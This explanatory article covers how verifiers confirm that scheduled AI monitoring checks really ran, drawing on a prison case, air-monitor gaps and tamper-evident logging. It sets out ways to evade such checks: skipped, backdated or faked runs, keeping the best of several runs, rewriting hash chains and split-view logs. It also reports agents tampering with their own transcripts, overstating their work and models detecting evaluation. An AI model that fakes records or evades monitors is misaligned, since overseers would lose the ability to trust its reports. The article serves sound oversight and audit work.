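# Verifying that scheduled AI monitoring checks were actually carried out

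## What must be shown when someone says a check was carried out

A scheduled check is a monitoring scan, inspection or evaluation of an AI system that someone has committed to run at stated times or intervals. How often checks run varies widely. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes how a team can collect tasks that an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) already handles well, and run them continuously so that a falling score reveals a fault. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for a risk assessment at least every 12 months, according to the law firm BCLP.

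Testing a system once, before release, misses a lot. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): developers run most pre-release tests in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, the same input can produce different outputs, and people keep using AI systems in new contexts. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and it lists how often to monitor and who should do it as basic questions that are still open.

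The people who rely on scheduled checks are usually not there to see whether they are carried out. Verification involves three roles. The operator is the organisation that runs the AI system and usually also runs the check. The verifier must decide afterwards, from evidence, whether the check took place as specified, and may be a regulator, an auditor, a customer or sometimes the operator's own board. The evader is a person, organisation or AI system that gains if its behaviour escapes the check. One party can hold two of these roles. For example, an operator whose release date depends on a good score could also be an evader.

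*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about an AI system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety, and counts "verifiable audits" among the unsolved problems. The maker of a log-signing tool, in a post on a European Commission discussion site titled *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, phrases the verifier's question about a record as "can I believe this one without believing you".

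### Six claims inside one sentence

An imaginary developer has one deployed model, which customers use both for chat and as an agent. The developer promises to send the model 400 requests for help with something harmful every Monday and count how often it complies. It also promises to run an automated scan of its agents' logs every hour for unauthorised actions. Over a year, that comes to 52 test runs, totalling 20,800 requests, and 8,760 scans. In January a regulator asks about the past year, and the developer answers that the checks were carried out.

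That answer contains six claims, one of which is that runs happened. If that claim is false, the other five are false too, but even if it is true, any one of the five can be false while the rest are true.

1. A run happened. This rules out invention, such as last week's results file with a new date on it. It also rules out an innocent error, where the scheduling software reports success because it launched the test, although the test crashed on the first question. Anthropic draws a similar line between an agent's transcript and the outcome: an agent can finish by announcing that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A log line reading "scan complete" has the same weakness.

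2. It happened at the stated time. This rules out backdating, and it rules out catching up. Suppose the developer forgets three Mondays and runs all three tests on the Friday before an audit. The answers are real, but a weakness that opened on the first of those Mondays has gone unnoticed for weeks. With the hourly scan, a delay of one working day may be all an evader needs.

3. It ran on the stated model or system. This rules out substitution: a more cautious model, or the right model behind stricter filters than customers get. The honest version of the failure is a test that still points at the old model after an update. "The system" has to include the software around the model, since, as Anthropic notes, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating that software and the model together.

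4. It followed the full stated procedure. This rules out shortcuts, such as a scan that reads only the first lines of each log, or a test that leaves out awkward questions. Suppose the model complies with 12 of the 400 requests, a rate of 3%, and all 12 are among the 40 hardest. Without those 40 the test returns a score of 0 out of 360.

5. The operator reported the result unaltered. This rules out editing the score, and also something less obvious, which is running the test several times and keeping the best run. Because a model's outputs vary from run to run, nobody has to falsify anything. A model with an even chance of passing the threshold on any one run will pass at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time.

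6. No scheduled run is missing. This rules out the silent gap. The developer may hold 51 flawless records and lack the 52nd, for the week when the score was bad or the servers were down. With the hourly scan, 8,759 runs out of 8,760 is a completion rate of 99.99%, and the absent hour may be the one in which an agent did something it should not have.

Auditors of company accounts already separate two of these ideas. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that the records include every event that happened. A timestamp on a results file helps show when a run took place but doesn't identify the model, so anyone assessing evidence needs to ask which of the six claims it bears on.

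Falsification is a realistic concern. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records, or falsifying them. Checking the form of a record gives little protection. Brandes took three synthetic records of decisions, made 164 variants with a single defect each, and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the scope were all empty. These results cover one format and defects that Brandes planted, so they do not estimate how real records would fare. The limit is general, however, because a false record with every field filled in passes a format check just as a true one does.

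### Auditable claims and their three verdicts

"The checks were carried out" is too loose to test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a chapter written with colleagues at the University of Southern California and Arizona State University, offers a way to tighten such statements. It adapts a step from professional assurance work, where a practitioner, before accepting a job, asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence is obtainable. A claim about an AI agent is auditable, on this definition, when its author has specified four things:

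- the policy that applies, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle the claim, obtainable from named writers;
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

All four must be in place before anyone reaches a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails before anyone has opened a file.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind met a policy. The claim is contradicted when the required records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported when every action within its scope conforms and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

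The chapter works through an invented case. A firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The auditable version of this claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. It is measured against version 3 of a policy, which requires a signed-in person to first approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment. Three separate systems write the records: the agent, the server that issues grants, and the mail gateway. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant. That one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. Another email falls in an hour of the server's log that the firm lost in a storage migration. The verdict for that email is undecidable, and Zhao warns against reporting a violation, because the grant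 may have existed even though no surviving record contains it.

One well-documented exception is enough to contradict a claim, but supporting it requires evidence about every action in scope. The chapter proves, under stated assumptions, that records written only by the audited party can never supply that evidence. The case and its records are constructed, and the chapter does not test the method on real claims.

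The same worksheet can tidy up the imaginary developer's statement, "we test our model every week".

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Policy and version | Misuse test protocol, version 2: put each of the 400 questions in the fixed question file once to the model version then serving customers, behind the same filters; grade the answers with grader version 5; report the number of harmful answers; if a run crashes, restart it and keep both records |
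| Actions and period | One run on each of the 52 Mondays from 4 January to 27 December 2027, starting and finishing within the day, in UTC |
| Records and writers | Full results with all 400 answers (the developer's test software); the list of model versions in service (the developer's deployment team); a count of the requests that reached the model (the outside company that hosts it); a dated receipt for each results file (a party outside the developer) |
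| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish that a Monday had no run or that a run departed from the protocol; supported if the records are complete and agree for all 52 runs; otherwise undecidable, with the missing record named |
| Out of reach | Whether the 400 questions are the right ones; how the model answers requests that are not among them |

The rewritten claim is longer and less suited to advertising, but it settles points that people would otherwise argue about later. The original "every week" allowed runs on a Sunday and the next day, then none for two weeks, and "our model" could have meant whichever model was convenient to check. The number of runs also needs to be stated carefully, because some years, including 2024, have 53 Mondays.

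One of the two differences between scheduled checks and the email case makes the verifier's work harder. Zhao assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it did not take. That is reasonable for emails that might break a rule, because a firm gains nothing by inventing them. But a firm that has promised to run a test has an incentive to record a run that never happened. The chapter's reasoning about omissions still applies, but a verifier of scheduled checks also needs evidence that each recorded run took place.

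Scheduled checks are easier to verify in one respect, because the schedule fixes how many there should be. If a test is due every Monday in March, a verifier knows how many records to expect before seeing any of them, whereas nobody can know in advance how many emails an agent will send that month. A missing record still does not prove that the developer skipped the test, since the test may have been run and its record lost. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle the question. An operator can solve much of this problem by promising to produce a record of each test as well as to run it. Failing to produce the record then breaks the promise whether or not the test took place.

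### Hashes, signatures, tamper-evidence and harnesses

Most methods for producing such evidence rest on a few technical ideas.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. NIST's glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function* defines it as the fixed-length output of a function for which nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, or two different inputs that give the same output. If the imaginary developer publishes the hash of its question file in January, a verifier who receives the file in December can recompute the hash and see whether anyone has changed a question.

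A digital signature ties data to whoever holds a particular private key. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, the signer signs with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify where the data came from and that nobody has altered them since. Chen, Moody and colleagues note in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* that a recipient can also use the signature to show a third party who signed. The signature does not show that the content is true, because an operator can sign an invented test result as easily as a real one.

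A log is tamper-evident when others can detect later changes to it, and tamper-proof when nobody can make such changes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, aim only for detection, because it is impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from altering or destroying records in its own custody. They also observe that no one will discover tampering unless someone examines the log. An operator that advertises "tamper-proof logs" is therefore claiming something that, according to Zhao, no evidence can establish.

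A harness is the software that runs an AI agent. It passes inputs to the model, calls tools on the model's behalf and usually writes the record of the run. Anthropic distinguishes this agent harness from an evaluation harness, which runs a set of tests, records the steps and grades the outputs. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes an evaluation harness as running a fixed set of scenarios on one saved version of a model. A verifier needs to know who controls the harness, because that party can usually decide what goes into the record.

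### A check that ran can still be a poor check

All six claims can be true of a test that measures very little. Records can show whether a check took place as specified, but judging whether the specification was any good requires examining the test itself. Brandes makes the same distinction for records of decisions, where a record can be faithful to what somebody decided even though the decision was wrong.

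A test that was carried out can still give misleading results. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for agents, found tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the grading software checked only one location. An agent could do the work properly and still fail. More troubling, Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. If they do, a weekly misuse test could run on time, in full and on the right model for a year and still make the model look safer than it is.

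Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, the chapter's own benchmark. One part of it scores methods for spotting AI agents whose configuration grants them more privileges than their task needs. A fresh run reproduced the full output byte for byte, which is about the strongest evidence of a run there can be. The score is F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both misses and false alarms. A combination of five rules based on published security guidance scored 0.654 overall, while a rule that simply flagged every configuration scored 0.601. On one of the six data sources, a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations scored a perfect 1.000, so a high score on that source reflected how the data was assembled.

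## Checks that never ran, and how their absence is noticed

A verifier who knows the schedule can notice that a record is missing. To judge what the gap means, the verifier also needs to know how runs go missing. The imaginary developer's hourly scan of agent logs could go wrong in five ways:

- Silent failure. A password expires or the scheduling program stops, and no scan starts. Nobody gets an error message, because the software that would send it isn't running either.
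- Lateness. The 02:00 scan runs at 09:00, when staff arrive and restart a server.
- Deliberate skipping. Someone switches the scan off for an hour in which they expect it to find something, or simply because it slows down other work.
- A run cut short. The scan reads 10,000 of 40,000 log entries, runs out of memory and saves what it has.
- A false record. No scan takes place, but someone files a result with no findings. An AI agent that overstates its own work can do the same.

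Comparing the records with the schedule can reveal a scan that failed, ran late, stopped early or never started, but not a false record, because the expected entry is there.

### A prison with complete paperwork

The US Justice Department inspector general's *Investigation and Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Custody, Care* (2023) describes several of these failures at the Metropolitan Correctional Center in New York, where the prisoner Jeffrey Epstein died by suicide on 10 August 2019.

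Staff in the prison's special housing unit had to make two kinds of scheduled check. At least twice an hour, an officer had to walk each of the six tiers and look at every prisoner, at irregular times no more than 40 minutes apart. At set hours, two officers had to count the prisoners, compare their totals and sign a slip. The prison's control centre compared the slips with its roster and cleared the count if the numbers matched.

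Staff carried out none of the five counts due between 4 p.m. on 9 August and 6.30 the next morning, and they made no rounds after about 10.40 p.m. The paperwork was still complete. One officer had signed more than 75 entries for rounds after midnight, 13 on each of six sheets, and told investigators that she usually filled in the sheets at the start of a shift. The control centre relied on false slips to clear the counts at 10 p.m., midnight, 3 a.m. and 5 a.m.

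Comparing the scheduled counts with the recorded ones would have found nothing missing, but two of the slips gave the wrong number. Staff had moved one prisoner out of the unit on the afternoon of 9 August, which left 72, and the slips for 10 p.m. and midnight still showed 73. A supervisor noticed the mismatch during the midnight count and corrected the roster. The slips for 3 a.m. and 5 a.m. then gave the right number, although nobody had done those counts either. Checking a reported number against a known one achieves little when the people reporting it can find out the expected answer. A result of "no findings" from a log scan is just as easy to predict, so a useful scan record needs some detail that nobody could fill in without reading the log.

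The prison service's standard safeguard against false entries was to keep each round sheet at the end of the tier, so that an officer had to walk the tier to sign it, but on 9 and 10 August the sheets were at the officers' desk.

Investigators established what had happened from witnesses, prison records and video, but the video was incomplete. A recorder fault on 29 July had stopped the prison from recording about half its cameras, although the live pictures continued as normal. Staff discovered the fault ten days later, on 8 August, and did not repair it until after Epstein's death. One camera in the unit was still recording, and its footage showed nobody entering his tier from the common area during those hours.

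One investigation after a notorious death cannot show how often staff falsify such records, but the practice seems to have started before that night. The same officer told DOJ OIG that she had never completed rounds every 30 minutes in that unit, and a colleague said he had seen officers skip them before.

### Air monitors that stop when bad air is coming

Proving that someone skipped a check on purpose is hard when equipment also breaks down by itself. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) addresses this problem statistically, using data from US air pollution monitors. State and local agencies run the monitors, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the readings to decide whether each county meets national standards. A county that fails faces expensive restrictions. The EPA typically lets a monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled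 data in a quarter, and it ignores the missing days.

The agencies often also forecast pollution and warn the public when they expect a bad day. The three economists could therefore tell from these alerts when an agency expected poor readings. If monitors stop only because of random faults, they should stop no more often around alerts than at other times.

The study began with a monitor on a fire station in Jersey City. In September 2013 it stopped for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade, during a traffic jam that officials caused by closing lanes to a nearby bridge. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. Mu and colleagues looked at 21 alerts in the city from 2007 to 2014. Away from alerts, the monitor produced data on 88% of scheduled days. In the seven days around an alert, the figure was 10.1 percentage points lower, and on the alert day and the day before it was 28.6 points lower.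 When the economists assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the shuffles produced a seven-day difference as large as the real one.

A repeat of the test covered 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, with data from 2004 to 2015. Chance alone should make about 5% of monitors look unusual, but 11.7% did. The excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. After correcting for the number of tests, 5.2% of monitors still stood out. Unusual monitors were more common in counties that had breached the standards, and 60% of the unusual monitors were in 14 metropolitan areas. The average monitor outside this group showed no change around alerts.

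EPA officials told the economists that the gaps may have an innocent explanation, since agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a bad spell. The link with breached standards counts against this as a general explanation, because a careful agency would do maintenance in clean counties too. Weather doesn't explain the gaps well either, because models trained on weather data could not predict which days would be missing. None of this proves intent at any one monitor. Mu and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in May 2026.

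The gaps make the air look cleaner, whatever their cause. The economists used readings from nearby monitors to estimate that fine-particle pollution at the unusual monitors exceeded the level of the annual standard on about 23% of the missing days.

A verifier of AI checks can use the same method. Suppose the imaginary developer missed three of its 52 Monday tests, a completion rate of 94%, and that all three were among the six Mondays that came just after a model update. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 1,105. The developer might reply that updates tend to break its test software, an innocent cause much like the EPA's maintenance. But it would still have failed to test the model in the weeks when a new weakness was most likely, and the completion rate alone would not have shown this.

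### Lapses that AI developers have disclosed

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, 11 companies have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework for advanced AI. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, ties a model's safeguards to its capabilities, so it depends on regular tests of those capabilities.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports the company's first review of its compliance with the policy. Anthropic had completed one set of evaluations three days late. A copy of the fuller wording at ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policy terms, gives the interval as three months. Some evaluations also omitted standard ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

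The missing techniques probably matter more than the lateness, though the lateness is easier to report, because without those techniques a model may look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk and said it had used the three days to improve the evaluations. This may well be right, but the company was assessing its own conduct.

The company concluded from the review that it needed a more flexible policy and a better process for tracking compliance. Better tracking makes it easier for a verifier to see that an evaluation was late, but a more flexible policy means that fewer evaluations count as late.

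A schedule needs to state when each run must start and when it must finish, because an interval alone can be read in different ways. Readers discussing *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about what a six-month interval committed the company to. One reader thought the intention was for evaluations to start at the six-month mark, and noted that the wording might allow them to start even later. If an evaluation takes three weeks, a run that starts at the six-month mark is on time if the interval sets the start date, but three weeks late if it sets the finish date.

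Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and has a section on the scope and timing of the company's risk reports. In March 2026 Anthropic also posted an update to its policy on reporting noncompliance and protecting those who report it. Such a policy can help an employee report a missed evaluation only after someone has noticed it.

### Making a missing scan visible

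Missed runs of the hourly scan can be detected automatically. The developer needs a list of expected scans, a signal sent after each one, and an alarm that goes off when a signal doesn't arrive.

Before 2027 begins, the developer publishes a register of all 8,760 scans due that year. Each entry has a number, a due time, the system to scan and the version of the procedure. The developer gives the verifier a copy, or publishes the register's hash, so that nobody can later shorten the register unnoticed. If planned maintenance will prevent a scan, the developer adds a dated amendment before the scan is due. A scan explained only afterwards still counts as missing, even if the explanation is true.

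Each scan takes its number from the register. Many programs instead number their runs with a counter that advances only when a run starts. If the scheduler is down all night, such a counter goes from 2,999 before the outage to 3,000 after it, and the records appear continuous. In the register, scan 3,000 is the one due at 23:00 UTC on 5 May, so it is missing if there is no record for that hour.

Each scan sends a short message called a heartbeat when it finishes, so a scan that crashes partway sends none. The heartbeat contains the scan's number, start and finish times, the number of log entries it was due to read, the number it read, and a hash of the results. A scan that read 10,000 of 40,000 entries shows up as incomplete. A second signal at the start would help staff tell a scan that crashed from one that never began.

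A separate program has its own copy of the register and waits for each heartbeat. If a heartbeat doesn't arrive within a set grace period after the scan was due, the program alerts a person. The length of the grace period is a compromise, because some scans will be slow for harmless reasons. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of healthy scans finish more than 15 minutes after they are due, 0.1% more than 30 minutes after, and 0.01% more than an hour after. A real developer would measure its own figures.

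| Grace period | False alarms a year | Longest time from an unauthorised action to the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | about 88 | 75 minutes |
| 30 minutes | about 9 | 90 minutes |
| 60 minutes | about 1 | 120 minutes |

The last column assumes that an evader acts just after one scan reads the log and that the next scan never runs. On these figures, 30 minutes looks like a sensible choice because it produces one false alarm roughly every six weeks. Staff would probably learn to ignore the alarms if there were 88 false ones a year.

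Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait until two scans in a row are missing. With a grace period of 15 minutes, that would cut false alarms from 88 a year to about one if delays were independent, but they often aren't, because a slow server tends to delay several scans in a row. The larger problem is that an evader who learned the rule could stop every second scan, 4,380 in a year, without setting off the alarm.

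The alarm should share as little as possible with the scan. If both run on the same server, a single power failure stops them both, and the silence looks like normal operation. The same applies to a shared network, cloud account, scheduling program or messaging service. If they share administrator access, anyone who can switch off the scan can also switch off the alarm. Ideally the alarm runs with another provider, under someone else's control, and alerts a person who doesn't report to the team that runs the scan.

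Even a separate alarm can break. To make such a failure noticeable, the alarm program can send the verifier a short daily message with the number of heartbeats it expected and received, so that a day without a message is a warning. Someone can also withhold a heartbeat on purpose from time to time to see whether anyone responds. Somebody also needs to be responsible for repairs. At the prison where Epstein died, staff knew about the camera recorder fault for two days before his death and had not fixed it.

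Once a day, someone compares the 24 expected scans with the records received and marks each scan as on time, late, incomplete or missing. A scan that arrives after the alarm stays marked as late, because the logs still went unread in the meantime. The comparison also picks up unexpected records, such as three results for the same hour, which may mean that someone repeated a scan until it produced a convenient result. The comparison doesn't depend on the alarm rule, so by the next day it would expose the evader who stops every second scan.

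These methods work well against accidents and against anyone who can only stop a scan. They are much less effective against someone who controls the program that sends the heartbeat, because that person can send one without scanning anything, just as the count slips in New York arrived on schedule without the counts being done.

### Counting a missing run as the worst result

Once a verifier knows that a run is missing, someone has to decide what the gap costs. The EPA's practice of ignoring missing days gives an agency a reason to miss the bad ones. Mu and colleagues set out the incentive in a simple model, which carries over to AI tests. Suppose *N* tests are due, and the operator reports *f* failures and *p* passes. It then tries to minimise

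V(*f*) + M(*N* − *f* − *p*) + *c*(*f* + *p*)

where V is the penalty for reported failures, M is the penalty for missing tests and *c* is the cost of each test. Both penalties rise faster as the numbers grow. The model assumes that the operator already knows which tests would fail, which is realistic if it can run them privately on a Saturday before the official run on Monday.

In the model, an operator reports a failure only when it has no passes left to report. It reports everything only if the first missing test would cost it at least as much as its last reported failure plus the cost of running a test. Suppose a failure costs the operator 100 and running a test costs 1. If a missing test costs 50, the operator saves 51 by skipping a test it knows will fail. If a missing test costs 100, skipping still saves 1, the cost of running the test. The incentive to skip disappears only when a missing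 test costs at least 101.

US power plants have worked under a rule of this kind. The Acid Rain Program requires them to measure their emissions continuously and to hold tradeable allowances for what they emit, so a higher figure costs them money. When an hour of data is missing, the plant must fill in a substitute value. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, the online text of the federal regulation, gives these substitutes for sulphur dioxide:

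| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | That average, or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | That average, or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
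| 80% to under 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Under 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | The same |

Below 80%, a plant generally can't gain by hiding a bad hour, because the substitute value is at least as high as anything it could have measured. Mu and colleagues report a belief that this strictness is the reason for the programme's near-perfect compliance record, and Zou said on a Resources podcast that it gives plants a very strong incentive not to miss data. The explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from a high compliance rate how much is due to the substitution rule and how much to the automatic equipment that plants have to install.

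This approach penalises operators for accidental outages as well as deliberate ones, and a small company without a spare server will suffer more than a large one. The emissions rule partly addresses this by being lenient at first. A plant with a good record that loses three hours of data uses the average of the neighbouring hours, which penalises it very little. In the two strictest bands, a plant with equipment for removing sulphur dioxide can use a lower substitute if it can show that the equipment was working properly during the gap.

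That would be too lenient for the hourly scan. Availability of 95% allows 438 missing hours a year. This may do little harm for emissions, because the regulator wants a total and each hour contributes a small part of it. But a single missed scan can be the one that matters, and averaging the hours on either side gives no information about what an agent did in that hour.

The same difference affects how a verifier should treat a missing weekly test. Suppose the developer's model complies with 3% of harmful requests in each of 51 weeks, and the last week's result is missing. If the verifier fills the gap with a hypothetical worst earlier score of 5%, the annual average rises only to 3.04%. But if the developer has promised that no week will exceed 4%, the same 5% breaks the promise. A worst-case rule therefore matters more when the claim covers each run separately than when it concerns an average.

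A reasonable rule for the scan would treat an unscanned hour as one in which an agent may have broken the rules, until someone has examined the logs from that hour. In the meantime, the developer could restrict what its agents may do. An honest developer that kept its logs could clear the hour within a day, though this would take some work and the scan would stay marked as late. A developer that also lost the logs would have to accept the worst case. That is harsh if the loss was an accident, but the developer was the one who could have paid for a backup.

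Even with these allowances, a heavy penalty for missed checks has two drawbacks. Where the schedule is voluntary, the penalty encourages operators to promise fewer checks. It also gives an operator that has missed a check a stronger reason to invent a result, so the rule works only to the extent that records are hard to fake.

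## Tamper-evident logs, timestamps and log witnesses

An operator can invent a record on the day of a scheduled check or change a genuine one later. Tamper-evident logs help detect later changes. They let a regulator confirm in December that a record from May has not changed since then, provided that someone other than the operator kept a short piece of data from the log in May.

### Chaining the records

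The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. For each new record *r*ᵢ, the keeper of the log computes a link

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

where H is a hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous link. The first record has no predecessor, so Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, starts the chain from a string of zeros. Each link depends on every record up to that point.

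Suppose the imaginary developer keeps its 8,760 scan records for 2027 in such a chain, and scan 3,000, due at 23:00 UTC on 5 May, caught an agent misbehaving. If the developer edits only that record, a verifier who recomputes the chain gets a different link 3,000 from the one in the log. If the developer deletes the record, link 3,001 no longer follows from link 2,999. But if the developer cuts the log off after record 2,999, the remaining chain is still valid, because there is no later link to contradict it. The published register would reveal this cut, but a log of everything an agent did has no such register, so missing records at the end can go unnoticed.

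In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how well a recorder for AI agents reveals tampering. They altered a log of 10,000 synthetic agent actions at ten positions, including the last two, then ran a verification program. With a hash chain alone, the program caught every swap of entries but only 90% of edits and 90% of deletions, because it always missed those made to the final entry.

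Even the 90% holds only if the tamperer leaves the later links unchanged. A developer that controls the log can edit record 3,000, then recompute its link and the 5,760 after it. At the 48 microseconds per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for chained logging, this takes about 0.3 seconds, and the new chain is as consistent as the old one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls and chains a record of each decision, acknowledges that if someone with privileged access rewrites the whole table, a verifier can detect it only by comparison with a hash stored elsewhere.

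The agents may also have a motive to tamper with logs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation by researchers from METR and Redwood Research into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The investigators documented agents' attempts to spoof, edit or delete evidence in their own transcripts.

The protection therefore comes from giving links to an outside party. If the developer sends the regulator each day's last link at midnight, the regulator receives link 3,000 on the night of 5 May. That link is 32 bytes long and depends on every scan record since New Year. If the developer later edits, drops or reorders any of those records, its chain will no longer produce the link the regulator holds. The developer can still rewrite the current day's records until midnight, so sending a link every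 hour would be better than sending one a day.

### Merkle trees

Proving that a record belongs to a hash chain can take a lot of data when the log is large, because the keeper has to supply everything between that record and a link the verifier already holds. Crosby and Wallach put the size of this proof at 800 MB for a randomly chosen record in a log of 80 million, and reduced it to 3 KB by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree.

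To build the tree, the keeper hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until a single hash, the root, is left. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies a version for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. In this version, the hash of a record *r* is H(0, *r*), and the hash of two neighbouring hashes *a* and *b* is H(1, *a*, *b*). The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a joined pair as a record. The keeper signs the root together with the number of records to produce what engineers call a checkpoint.

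An inclusion proof shows that a given record is in the log. For example, suppose a verifier has the root of an eight-record log and wants to check record 3. The keeper sends three hashes: the hash of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. The verifier hashes record 3 and combines the result with these three in turn. If the final hash equals the root, record 3 was in the log when the keeper signed the root, because nobody can feasibly find a different record that leads to the same root.

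A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the verifier saved the root when the log had four records, and now receives the root for eight. The keeper sends the joint hash of records 5 to 8. The verifier combines it with the saved root and compares the result with the new root. If the keeper has altered any of the first four records, they will differ.

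For a log of *n* records, an inclusion proof takes at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof takes at most one more. For the year's 8,760 hourly scans, the developer needs at most 14 hashes of 32 bytes each (448 bytes) to prove that a given record is in the log, and at most 15 (480 bytes) to prove that the year-end log extends any earlier version.

The imaginary developer could do without the tree, because the hashes of all its scan records total about 280 KB, which any regulator can download and check as a plain chain. The tree becomes useful when a developer logs every action of every agent, or when several outsiders each want to check a few records without receiving the rest.

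Short proofs help only if someone asks for them. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever submits an event immediately passes the keeper's signed commitment on to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Certificate Transparency gives submitters a signed receipt. Anyone who sees the receipt can later request an inclusion proof, and if the log can't produce one, it isn't working correctly.

### Split views and the witnesses who prevent them

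A developer that hands out roots can still cheat by keeping two logs and showing them to different people, which engineers call a split view. Suppose that its model complied with 6% of harmful requests on Monday 4 January. The developer shows a log with the 6% figure to its auditor, who talks to the staff who ran the test, and shows customers a log that is identical except that the figure is 3%. Both logs are valid trees with valid proofs.

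Hash functions alone don't prevent a developer from keeping two versions of a log and showing them to different people. Kao proves that nobody can feasibly make two different sequences of records end in the same link, and calls this property non-equivocation. But a developer with two logs has two final links, which don't need to match. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log could defeat Certificate Transparency's auditing by showing different versions to different clients, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. When Bindschaedler and colleagues forked their test log at ten positions, neither the hash chain nor the hash tree revealed any of the forks.

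The auditor and the customers would discover the trick if they compared roots. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the roots they receive, or that the keeper publish each root where everyone sees the same one. Sigsum, a logging project, built the comparison into the log by using witnesses.

A log witness is an independent party that signs the current state of a log after checking that it extends the state the witness signed before. According to the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for such services, the witness needs to remember only the latest checkpoint for each log. When the keeper submits a new one, the witness takes these steps:

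1. It checks the keeper's signature.
2. It checks that the keeper's proof starts from the checkpoint the witness last signed, and that the log has not become shorter.
3. It checks the consistency proof. If the log has not grown, the new root must be identical to the old one.
4. It saves the new checkpoint, and only then returns its own signature with the time.

A truncated log fails at step 2 and an edited one at step 3. The witness must compare and save in one uninterrupted operation. Otherwise a keeper that submits two checkpoints at almost the same moment could roll the witness back to the shorter log.

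Witnesses don't check the contents of the records. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of device software, where a witness could not tell whether the software was legitimate. A witness would likewise sign a log of scan results even if the results were invented.

### How many witnesses have to collude

With a single witness, the developer needs to corrupt only one party, and an outage at that party leaves new checkpoints unsigned. Verifiers can instead name *n* witnesses and accept a checkpoint once *k* of them have signed. Niels Möller (2023) worked out on Sigsum's mailing list what an attacker would then need. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting logs, so the attacker does best to show each log to half of the honest witnesses and have the dishonest ones sign both. With *d* dishonest witnesses, each log gets *d* + (*n* − *d*)/2 signatures,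 give or take rounding. That reaches *k* when *d* is at least

2*k* − *n*

and if this comes to zero or less, the keeper can split the view without any help. A high *k* has a cost, because *n* − *k* + 1 witnesses can block the log simply by refusing to sign.

| Witnesses | Signatures required | Colluders needed for a split view | Refusals needed to block the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
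| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 15 | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Möller concludes that the number of witnesses required to sign, *k*, should be more than two-thirds of the total, *n*. The log is then safe from split views and refusals as long as at least *k* witnesses are honest. With three witnesses or fewer, all of them must sign, so four is the smallest number that allows for a missing signature.

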